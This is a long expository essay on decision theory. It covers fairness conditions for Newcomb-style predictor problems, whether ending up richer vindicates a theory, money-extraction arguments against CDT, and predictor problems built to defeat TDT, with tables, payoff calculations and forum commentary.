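To make this concrete, suppose that there are equal numbers of Scots and English, that 90% of Scots take one box and 90% of the English take both, and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. It is right 90% of the time about each choice. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, the same as with any predictor of that accuracy. But the results look different once we separate the nationalities:

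| | Scottish agent | English agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each agent would earn $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and an English agent can't get the million by becoming a one-boxer. The predictor uses nationality, so the problem is not decision-determined, even though one-boxers are on average much richer. To judge whether a problem is fair, we therefore need to know how the predictor makes its predictions as well as how accurate it is. The usual description of Newcomb's problem leaves out how the predictions are made.

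MacAskill uses the example against FDT. He thinks an FDT agent would treat nationality as merely correlated with its choice and take both boxes, and that most realistic predictors would work similarly. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If some physical process both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in the box, FDT presumably recommends taking both boxes. If instead somebody inspects the process, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and fills the box for that reason, FDT presumably recommends taking only one. He finds it arbitrary that putting a person in the causal chain should change the right choice, especially since that person might understand only part of what they are doing.

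This is also a problem for the definition of fairness. A predictor that scans brains reads a trait too, but a good enough scan would probably detect that a Scot had been convinced by the argument for two-boxing, whereas her being Scottish would not change. Some traits follow the decision more closely than others, so fairness should also be a matter of degree. Yudkowsky accepts something like this when he calls some real situations decision-contaminated, meaning that the outcome depends partly on the sort of decision an agent makes and partly on other things, such as how easily the agent blushes.

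### Same behaviour, different code

Suppose two programs both take one box, but one is short and the other is very long. A predictor that can only analyse short programs will fill the box for the short one and may leave it empty for the long one. The programs would then get different amounts for the same choice, even though the predictor is only trying to forecast that choice and has no preference about how they reach it.

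The forum discussion *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* concerns a case in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor, but the predictor can't simulate the agent. The poster accepts the FDT paper's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair because only the decision matters, but doubts that it applies to a predictor that can err when an agent's algorithm is too complex.

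The replies disagree. One contributor has defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he considers basically equivalent: single-player games, programs that can consult an oracle about whether any program will halt, and formulas in provability logic. He can't translate the limited predictor into any of them, and he has found no fair class for programs without an oracle. Another imagines a long series of these encounters in which the predictor learns from earlier results. It would eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the source code looked like, so only the policy would matter. This makes the problem fair in the long run, but the long program could still lose money in the early rounds.

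A third contributor would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks his example captures something about bargaining. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1. It earns less because it is the better predictor, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that more intelligence is always an advantage.

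The two programs do not face a decision-determined problem under Yudkowsky's definition, because the payoff depends on their length. A predictor that made mistakes at random, equally often for every agent, would fit the definition. The limited predictor is a hard case because its mistakes fall on agents with a particular kind of code.

### Is the condition drawn to suit one-boxers?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that its fairness condition is "tailored to FDT". The condition requires that the outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour, but each side can interpret "depend" differently. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. A defender of CDT will insist that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the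 agent can't control by the time it chooses. Schwarz sees no independent criterion by which FDT always outperforms the other theories.

The smoking lesion problem adds to this worry. Taken strictly, Yudkowsky's definition excludes the gum version because having the gene is a property of the agent. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count the $1,000 that EDT loses in the smoking version against EDT. This is consistent if they treat the lesion as bad luck that strikes followers of every theory equally often, since the payoff then depends only on chance and the act. An EDT agent wouldn't see the lesion this way, because it would take abstaining as evidence that it doesn't have the lesion.

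The reply is that the condition doesn't refer to any particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Newcomb's predictor penalises two-boxers and rewards one-boxers whatever their reasons. Even the alphabetical agent would get the million if "one box" came first in its list. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so the condition excludes none of the problems on which CDT is supposed to be unbeatable.

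This answers the charge that Newcomb's problem is no better than the Discrimination problem, but it does not fully answer Schwarz. A two-boxer could propose that only action-determined problems are fair. That condition makes no reference to a particular theory either, and CDT is unbeatable under it. One-boxers therefore need a separate reason to count problems that depend on predictions as fair.

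Yudkowsky considers a general objection to including them. On this view, decisions are meant to bring about good effects through one's acts, so a predictor that responds to the decision in advance exploits a side effect, much like one that pays people to believe the sky is green. He answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises to reward a driver after reaching home, but he can't lie convincingly and would have no selfish reason to pay once he was there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. A selfish driver who is a good judge of character will rescue only those who would pay, and does so to make a profit rather than to reward irrationality.

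People also judge one another in this way, though less accurately. Yudkowsky argues that even a dependence of 0.0001 on the sort of decision one makes would make CDT's calculations slightly wrong. A defender of CDT can point out that paying also builds a reputation, which is an ordinary causal effect. Yudkowsky replies that reputation accounts for every case only if others judge us strictly by our past acts, and never by a blush or a stutter.

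The hitchhiker case gives a reason, independent of any decision theory, to care about problems with predictors. It doesn't settle what the hitchhiker should do once he is safely home. Schwarz holds that how someone came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what they should do in it. On that view, the hitchhiker should keep the $100, even though people who would keep it tend to be left in the desert.

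## Whether ending up richer shows that a theory is right

People who accept Newcomb's problem as a fair test can still disagree about what an agent's earnings in it show. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered on behalf of two-boxers, and philosophers now use his title as the name of an argument against CDT:

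1. One-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers.
2. One-boxers and two-boxers face the same problem.
3. If a theory's followers foreseeably do worse than other agents in the same problem, this counts against the theory.

CDT tells agents to take both boxes, so if all three premises are true, Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. Some philosophers think the argument is decisive, while *Richness and rationality* (2018) argues that it leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

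### Who ends up richer

Two-boxers usually grant that one-boxers get richer. Lewis wrote of the one-boxers, "They have their millions and we have our thousands."

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick's original story doesn't even show that one-boxers end up richer, because it only describes what the agent believes about the predictor, and an agent can be very confident in a fraud. Greene therefore imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs match the real chances, so that an agent who is 99% confident in the predictor faces one that is right 99% of the time. He thinks that everyone who says one-boxers get rich must be assuming something like this. The assumption seems harmless, since we wouldn't blame a flu treatment for failing to cure people who only think they have flu.

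But the premise is about one-boxers, and it doesn't show that EDT makes people rich in general. If both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents alike take both and tend to end up poor.

EDT does even worse in a betting problem devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfectly reliable soothsayer tells the agent whether it will win its bet. An EDT agent that hears it will win prefers the Red Sox bet because it wins $2 rather than $1. If it hears it will lose, it still prefers the Red Sox bet, which loses $1 rather than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game on average. Always betting on the Yankees would gain $0.70. Schwarz notes that CDT agents consistently do better than EDT agents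 when this bet is repeated. Anyone who thinks that ending up richer in Newcomb's problem shows that EDT is right should therefore count its losses here against it.

### Whether everyone has the same options

Joyce argued in 1999 that one-boxers and two-boxers have different opportunities. If the predictor is accurate, a one-boxer typically chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. The two-boxer takes the larger of its two amounts, while the one-boxer takes the smaller of its two. On this view, the one-boxer is richer only because it started in a better situation.

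In Joyce's version of the problem, a rich psychologist predicts on Friday whether a bank customer would accept a $1,000 bill from him, and pays a million dollars into her account if he expects her to refuse. When he stops her on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her the bill, refusing it can't put any money in the account.

Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this obviously isn't evidence for CDT. One-boxers can object that the host responds to the guests' opinions, not to a forecast of their choices, so the dinner is more like the Discrimination problem than Newcomb's. The dinner still shows that we can't compare how well people did without considering what they had to choose from.

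Spencer and Wells make the same point by imagining that each agent chooses in a room containing only the boxes. One-boxers almost always choose in a room with more than a million dollars, and two-boxers in a room with $1,000. Spencer and Wells call this unequal environmental fortune. In their two-button example, every room contains exactly $105, yet agents who use their left hand end up richer. Spencer and Wells conclude that agents who use their right hand are poorer because they choose irrationally. So they accept riches as evidence of rationality only when everyone has the same amount within reach.

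A one-boxer can reply that the rooms differ only because the agents do. If the predictor goes by nationality, an English agent is poor through bad luck. If the predictor examines the decision itself, an agent gets into the rich room by being the kind that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent needs to do nothing more than that. They argue that it controls what it chooses, even if it doesn't control which decision procedure it runs.

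Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue. Erica, a one-boxer, says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality as long as people repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way. Chloe, a two-boxer, objects that this compares people who had different opportunities. When Erica asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe turns to familiar formulations of CDT. But if we can identify fair comparisons only by using CDT, those comparisons can't give CDT independent support.

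Two followers of the same theory can also face different options. In a problem from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent can also toss a coin to decide. The predictor always foresees whether the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land. Before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes the agent took. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

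Under one form of CDT that Schwarz finds attractive, an agent that makes the two decisions separately takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. An agent that must make both decisions at once tosses the coin and bets against the predictor. It gets $125 if the box is full and $25 if it is empty, or $75 on average. The second agent has more control over what happens but ends up poorer, because the predictor tends to give it worse options. Two agents can therefore follow the same decision theory and earn different amounts.

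### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

The different-options reply explains why two-boxers are poor but doesn't show that they choose correctly. Spencer and Wells can't use the usual dominance argument to show this, because they think causal dominance gives the wrong answer in the button example.

Their replacement starts from an option's actual value, which is what the agent would get by choosing it. Agents usually can't tell which option has the highest actual value, so they have to rely on expectations. But in Newcomb's problem, an agent knows that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, and still knows this after deciding to take both. Spencer and Wells argue that an agent with such stable knowledge is rationally required to choose the option it knows is best. The principle doesn't apply to the buttons, because deciding to press the white one is evidence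 that the money is in the black box.

To resist this argument, a one-boxer has to deny that the objectively best option is the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested measuring an option instead by what the agent would expect from it after learning every fact that choosing it gives no evidence about. Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater case. Suppose that box A contains $100, box B is empty and the envelope contains $40. It seems clear that box A is the objectively best option, but Ahmed's measure picks the envelope. A committed one-boxer may not find this so clear, since the argument relies on intuitions about what "best" means when a predictor has filled the boxes.

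### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Lewis replied to the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because only irrational agents were going to get one. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued similarly in 1978 that if someone who is good at predicting behaviour rewards irrational choices, irrational people will do well, but that this is no reason to copy them.

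Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. This can explain the occasional success of a theory we already know to be bad, such as choosing alphabetically or, in their view, EDT, which loses in the smoking lesion problem. But two-boxers can't dismiss the one-boxers' earnings by assuming that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the point in dispute.

Greene thinks the predictor does not reward irrationality. The predictor pays agents it expects to take one box. If it rewarded irrationality, it would also have to pay someone who took both boxes out of superstition. Greene suggests that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis only meant that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. On that reading, two-boxers should just accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

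Agents who always choose the act with the best effects can also end up badly off when there is no predictor. In a puzzle called Satan's Apple, Eve is offered an apple cut into infinitely many slices, and God will expel her from Eden only if she eats infinitely many of them. No single slice affects whether she is expelled, so she eats every one and is expelled. Greene doubts that we can blame this on an inability to commit herself in advance, since each choice she made was the best one available.

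### Judging acts and judging theories

A two-boxer can also deny that a theory is worse if its followers do worse. In the forum dialogue *Why one-box?*, someone defending two-boxers accepts that one-boxing agents win, and that anyone who expects a future prediction should become a one-boxer. But the two-boxer judges a decision only by the winnings it causes, and taking both boxes gives the agent an extra $1,000. One commenter replaces the million with the life of the agent's daughter, and says he would then take one box without hesitation. The reply is that the daughter dies because of what kind of agent her parent was at the time of the prediction, which the parent can no longer change.

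Greene explains the disagreement by comparing decision theory with drug trials, in which a researcher changes one thing, the independent variable, and observes what happens to another. Taking both boxes earns more if we change only the agent's act and hold the prediction fixed, but one-boxing theories earn more if we change the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond. Both results are about causes, so Greene sees the dispute as one about what to vary in the experiment, not how to define expected utility.

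He argues for varying the theory. If we remove every difference in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd for rationality itself to hold an agent back. He calls theories chosen by their results "success-first", and traces the approach to the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Players who choose at random win half the time, but most people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

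Yudkowsky and Soares also treat success as the most important measure. They say everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. They also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, whereas a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT in future predictor problems. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that what is rational can change over time in this way.

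Greene judges a theory by its average result over the problems that a world contains. In a world with only ordinary Newcomb problems, EDT beats CDT. If the world also contains transparent versions, a theory that takes one box in both kinds of problem beats EDT and CDT. He excludes problems that reward or punish agents for following a particular theory, and requires that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. Even so, he suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. Success-first theories therefore don't guarantee an unbeatable agent, and which theory does best on average depends on the mix of problems.

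It is also hard to find a general rule that passes the test. Greene considers three earlier proposals:

- **David Gauthier** would have agents follow whatever plan was best at an earlier time. This recommends one-boxing only if the earlier time is before the prediction, and Gauthier doesn't say which time to use.
- **Edward McClennen** would have agents keep resolutions they have actually made. An agent that first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of it has made no resolution, so it takes both.
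- **Christopher Meacham** would have agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. An agent without evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. If Meacham's rule uses causal expected utility, as Greene thinks it must to get the smoking lesion right, one-boxing is best only if the agent gives more than a 0.001 probability to being early enough to influence a near-perfect predictor. Greene sees no clear way to assign that probability.

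Greene's own test also has a gap, because an agent's adoption of a theory can't influence a forecast made before the agent was born. He says an experiment on such a case would measure the success of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. His causal defence of one-boxing therefore covers fewer predictor problems than FDT does.

### What success costs in a particular case

A policy that does well on average can do terribly in the situation an agent is actually in. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that costs the victim $1,000,000. She blackmails only people she predicts will pay. Someone who would pay always loses $1,000. If she wrongly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse, refusing costs $1,000,000e on average, so it is the better policy whenever e is below 0.001. FDT agents then refuse even after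 receiving the demand, when refusing costs them $1,000,000 and paying would cost $1,000.

*On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received such a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT lose $1,000 and those who follow FDT lose $1,000,000. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might want one that refuses to pay. But the engineer might do as well by building a vengeful CDT agent, which would rather suffer than let the blackmailer profit.

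MacAskill gives a harsher example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free and the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right one. The agent sees a bomb in the left box. FDT still recommends taking that box, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb there and so save $100. MacAskill thinks the agent should obviously pay the $100.

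Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children will make his life miserable, but who would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. A commenter replies that FDT makes its followers more likely to exist. Whether FDT loses therefore depends on whether the comparison includes people who were never born.

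In the comments, Schwarz proposes comparing theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He expects selfish CDT agents to do better by this measure, but accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

### A buyer who could walk away

These comparisons all set one agent's earnings against another's. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, instead look for a problem in which a CDT agent gives away money it could have kept. Newcomb's problem isn't an example, because a CDT agent expects the opaque box to be empty and so would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

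In their problem, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller made a prediction the day before, and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to buy:

| Seller predicted | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

The buyer and the predictor both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys for $1, it contains $3 only if she was wrong. Buying therefore loses him $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so he should apparently keep his dollar, as EDT and other one-boxing theories recommend.

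CDT recommends buying. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to the three predictions before taking his own choice into account. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box contains money with probability 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. After paying, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

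Losing money in this sale is worse than earning less than the followers of another theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that followers of any theory will earn less than followers of another if someone pays the second group. But a predictor can't take money that way from an agent who is free to leave. The buyer in their problem could have declined and lost nothing, whatever the seller had predicted, so he can't blame his loss on a lack of good options. If she expected him to buy box 1, he could even have made $2 by buying box 2. The seller also profits from his mistake, so she has a reason to set up the sale, whereas nobody makes money by running Newcomb's problem.

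The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance, which is a reply to any defender of CDT who says that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she filled a box at random, she would be right half the time about someone who always buys. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she makes a profit on average by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million.

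The buyer could also toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the buyer gains $0.50 on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better, so some CDT agents would never toss it. A seller who can see the toss could also empty both boxes. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the CDT buyer goes back to picking a box himself.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the problem so that the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and under CDT he treats that future purchase as an event to forecast. He expects it to lose him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent who expected to switch to CDT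 on Tuesday would also pay.

A CDT agent could follow the policy it would have committed itself to on Monday. It would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but it would still buy a box if the sale came without an earlier offer. It is more effective to have the agent use several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the worst of them. Each box is probably empty on one of these sets, so the agent buys neither. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because together they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone on every set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but a two-boxer can agree, adopt the worst-case rule and still take both boxes.

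## Problems that simulate one chosen theory

Yudkowsky designed TDT to succeed where CDT fails, above all in Newcomb's problem. In 2012, a forum user called drnickbone looked for equally fair problems in which TDT does worse than CDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two. In both, the predictor always simulates a TDT agent and never checks which theory the chooser follows, yet a TDT chooser ends up with less money than its rivals.

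### Two problems aimed at TDT

The simulated Newcomb problem uses the usual boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. Before the agent enters the room, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if that agent takes both. The predictor, which has always told the truth before, explains all this to the real agent but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

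A TDT agent reasons as it would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same algorithm on the same problem, so both make the same choice. The real agent gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two, so it takes one box.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, as always, but this time the opaque box is full, so the agent gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same, because it can follow the TDT agent's reasoning and conclude that the box is full, and its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents.

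A TDT agent gets only $1,000 less than the others, but the predictor can increase the difference by putting more in the transparent box. If that box holds $999,999, a TDT agent still takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, while agents that take both get $1,999,999. Once the transparent box holds more than a million dollars, a TDT agent takes both boxes too. The opaque box is then empty, and every agent that takes both gets the same amount.

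In the ten-box problem, one of ten numbered boxes holds $1,000,000, and an agent that takes more than one box gets nothing. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

A TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore the smallest of the ten probabilities with which it picks the boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and only when all ten are equal. The agent therefore does best to pick each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten. CDT and EDT agents can work this out and take box 1. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent would win one time in a hundred, while the CDT and EDT agents would still win every time.

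| Problem | TDT agent | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulated Newcomb problem | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ten-box problem, on average | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The simulated Newcomb problem only hurts theories that recommend one-boxing. If the predictor simulated a CDT agent instead, the opaque box would be empty for everybody. A CDT agent would get $1,000, and no agent could get more. It is harder to say what happens if the predictor simulates a CDT agent in the ten-box problem. The agent wants the box that probably holds the money, but if it settles on one, the simulated agent settles on it too and the money goes somewhere else. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested several outcomes, including an endless loop, without agreeing on any. (A more careful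 version of the construction works against any theory, which is the basis of a general argument that every theory can be outperformed.)

### Whether the predictor can keep its word

Some commenters doubted that the problems are coherent. If the predictor always tells the truth, it must also do so when it tells the simulated agent that it has already run a simulation. That would require an earlier simulation, and so on without end.

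The predictor can avoid this by telling all agents that they may be simulations. It also doesn't need to work out what the simulated boxes contain, because it can stop each simulation as soon as the agent has chosen. One commenter wrote the simulated Newcomb problem as a short program, in which the TDT agent avoids the regress by reasoning about the program's source code instead of running it.

Another commenter suggested that the TDT agent does better if the simulated agents' winnings are counted. In the simulated Newcomb problem, the real and simulated TDT agents would get $2,000,000 between them, against $1,001,000 for a CDT agent. In the ten-box problem, the real agent and ten simulated ones would each have a 10% chance of $1,000,000, for an average total of $1,100,000. But this argument only works if the simulated agents keep their money and the real agent cares that they do. The problem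 can be restricted to the real agent's winnings by specifying that the simulations end without a payout.

If a simulated agent knew it wouldn't get paid, it would take one box for the benefit of the real agent, and the real agent could then take both. But neither agent knows whether it is real or simulated, so neither can use this plan. An agent might try to find out by looking for flaws in its surroundings, such as stars in the wrong places. The predictor can prevent this by putting the agent in a sealed room and simulating the room too.

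### Whether the problems are fair

drnickbone argues that both problems are at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how it decides or what it would do in other problems. The Discrimination problem is different, because there the predictor checks which theory the chooser follows. In the simulated Newcomb problem, the predictor follows the same procedure for everyone, and anyone who walks in finds $1,001,000 in the room.

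Two-boxers excuse their smaller winnings by saying that the winners had more money available to them. That excuse doesn't apply to TDT here, because the TDT agent and the CDT agent choose in identical rooms, and the TDT agent leaves with $1,000 less. Spencer and Wells accept the excuse for two-boxers, so they ought to count this result against TDT.

The problems also seem to satisfy Yudkowsky's condition that the mechanism use no fact about the agent except its choice. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, whoever is choosing. Described this way, the problem doesn't depend on a prediction of the chooser. But the description is correct only because TDT agents take one box. If they took both, the opaque box would be empty for everyone. So every agent except a TDT agent can treat the payoffs as settled before it decides.

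One commenter concluded that TDT agents don't really face the same problem as the others. The predictor has said that the simulated agent runs TDT, so every other agent can infer that it isn't the simulated one. A TDT agent lacks this information because it runs TDT, not because of anything it decides. Other commenters agreed that this is unfair, but thought Yudkowsky's definition doesn't exclude this kind of unfairness.

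One repair is to count a problem as unfair if the predictor simulates a particular theory instead of the agent actually facing the problem. Newcomb's problem would still be fair. But a predictor can run a computation that always gives the same answer as a TDT agent even if its instructions never mention TDT, and there may be no general way to recognise such computations.

Another commenter proposed testing a problem's fairness with a coin whose fall the predictor can foresee. A problem is fair if an agent that chooses by tossing the coin gets what it would have got by reaching the same choice through its usual reasoning. Newcomb's problem passes this test, but the simulated Newcomb problem fails because an agent that takes both boxes on a coin toss gets $1,001,000, while a TDT agent that reasoned its way to taking both would get $1,000. The commenter soon noticed that the test gives bad results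 in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player may respond to whether the other player is trying to predict it. An agent that tosses a coin isn't predicting anybody, so it could get a different response.

Defenders of TDT can also complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but drnickbone points out that two-boxers make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers who reject the two-boxers' complaint need a reason to accept it here.

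### Choosing at random

Agents can often protect themselves from a hostile predictor by being unpredictable. Suppose the predictor simulates whichever agent is choosing, and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent doesn't take. An agent that always makes the same choice gets nothing, but one that tosses a coin the predictor can't foresee wins half the time, and no agent can do better. The same reasoning applies to choosing the combination for a safe, or an escape route when guards are trying to guess it.

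Randomising fails in the ten-box problem because of the tie-break rule. The predictor only needs to know that the TDT agent is equally likely to pick each of the ten boxes, not which one it will pick on a given occasion. It then follows the rule and puts the money in box 1. If the predictor broke ties at random instead, nobody would know where the money was, and every agent would win one time in ten.

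A commenter suggested that the predictor shouldn't have direct access to the probabilities. If it had to estimate them by counting how often the simulated agent picks each box, one box would come out lowest by chance, and no rival could work out which. The reply is that a predictor with the agent's source code may be able to prove that the probabilities are equal. If it can't, it can run a billion simulations and treat frequencies as tied when they differ by no more than chance would produce.

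A TDT agent could exploit this tolerance by picking box 1 very slightly more often than the others. Its chance of winning would still be almost exactly 10%, because after a billion runs the typical error in each frequency is only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

Randomising doesn't help in the simulated Newcomb problem either. Let x be the probability that a TDT agent takes one box, and suppose that the real and simulated agents randomise independently. The opaque box is then full with probability x, and the average earnings are:

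- TDT agent: $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x)
- Any other agent that takes both boxes: $1,000,000x + $1,000

The TDT agent is behind by $1,000x. This gap and the agent's own earnings are both largest when x = 1. The agent can draw level only by setting x to 0, which leaves everyone with $1,000, so it would have to give up $999,000 to avoid losing by $1,000.

### Telling copies apart

"TDT" refers to a family of possible programs, and the predictor has to simulate one of them. drnickbone asks whether this makes the problems ambiguous, and other commenters see it as a way around the problems. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment giving the program's name. The predictor announces that it simulated Alice. Alice can't distinguish herself from the simulated program, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob sees that the simulated program has a different name,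 works out that it took one box, and takes both, getting $1,001,000.

One of Drnickbone's two worries about this is that programs that treat themselves as separate whenever their code differs may stop cooperating. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a million dollars only if the other declines $1,000. Alice and Bob both decline and get a million each if they regard their choices as linked, but if they regard them as separate, both take the $1,000 and get nothing more. Treating their choices as separate would therefore leave each of them $999,000 worse off here, although it earns Bob an extra $1,000 in the simulated Newcomb problem.

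One commenter thought that Alice and Bob could have both benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces a program that matches their own except for the name. Their situations are symmetrical, so the same reasoning should lead both to cooperate. In the simulated Newcomb problem, the simulated Alice faces a problem based on her exact code, but Bob faces one based on somebody else's. He can therefore treat his choice as independent of hers in that problem and still treat their choices as linked in the prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter objected that Bob must give the same answer in both problems to the question of whether Alice is a copy of him. The proposal works if Bob instead asks whether he and Alice face the same problem.

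It is less clear how much an agent must differ from the simulated one before their choices are no longer linked. TDT agents are supposed to look for computations that are logically equivalent to their own, not for identical program text. A variant of TDT that converts every dollar amount into yen before choosing should recognise that it will choose as the original does, so it may be no more able than Alice to take both boxes. In harder cases, an agent would have to prove that two programs make the same choice without first proving what either chooses.

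Drnickbone's other worry is more serious. The predictor can simulate Bob instead of Alice, and Bob then gets $1,000,000 while Alice gets $1,001,000. For each TDT program that takes one box when it recognises its own code, there is a problem in which its near-copies beat it. So no single program in this family is unbeatable, even if the family as a whole does well.

The predictor can also keep the code secret. If it says only that it simulated some TDT program, Bob doesn't know whether that program was his. Suppose the chance that it was his is q, and the other programs choose independently. Taking one box then adds $1,000,000q to Bob's expected earnings and costs him $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if q is more than 0.001. One commenter held that an agent should take one box if there is any chance that it is the simulated one, which is too strong.

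A similar trick for the ten-box problem is to give each TDT agent a random bit when it is built. Agents with one value always take box 1, and agents with the other always take box 2. If the predictor simulates one such agent, it puts the money in whichever of those boxes that agent doesn't take. A TDT agent then has a 50% chance of having the opposite bit and winning. A CDT agent that doesn't know the bit also has a 50% chance, so the two tie. But if the predictor reveals the bit, other agents can again find the money every time, and agents with that exact program again win at most 10% of the time. The predictor could also build a new TDT agent for each simulation. The simulated agents would take box 1 about half the time and box 2 the other half, so the predictor would put the money in box 3 and TDT agents would never win.

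An agent that expected such a problem might instead rewrite itself to follow CDT. One reply is that the simulated agent would do the same, so the opaque box would be empty and the agent would get $1,000. This assumes that the simulation includes the moment when the agent can rewrite itself. If the predictor simulates the original program regardless, the rewritten agent gets $1,001,000. That would be a problem for TDT's supporters, who recommend the theory partly because its followers shouldn't need to rewrite themselves.

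### How often such problems would arise

drnickbone also asks whether predictors are more likely to offer agents Newcomb's problem than problems like these. Several commenters thought this mattered more than fairness. If every theory has some problem designed to defeat it, the best theory could still be the one that does best in the problems agents actually meet.

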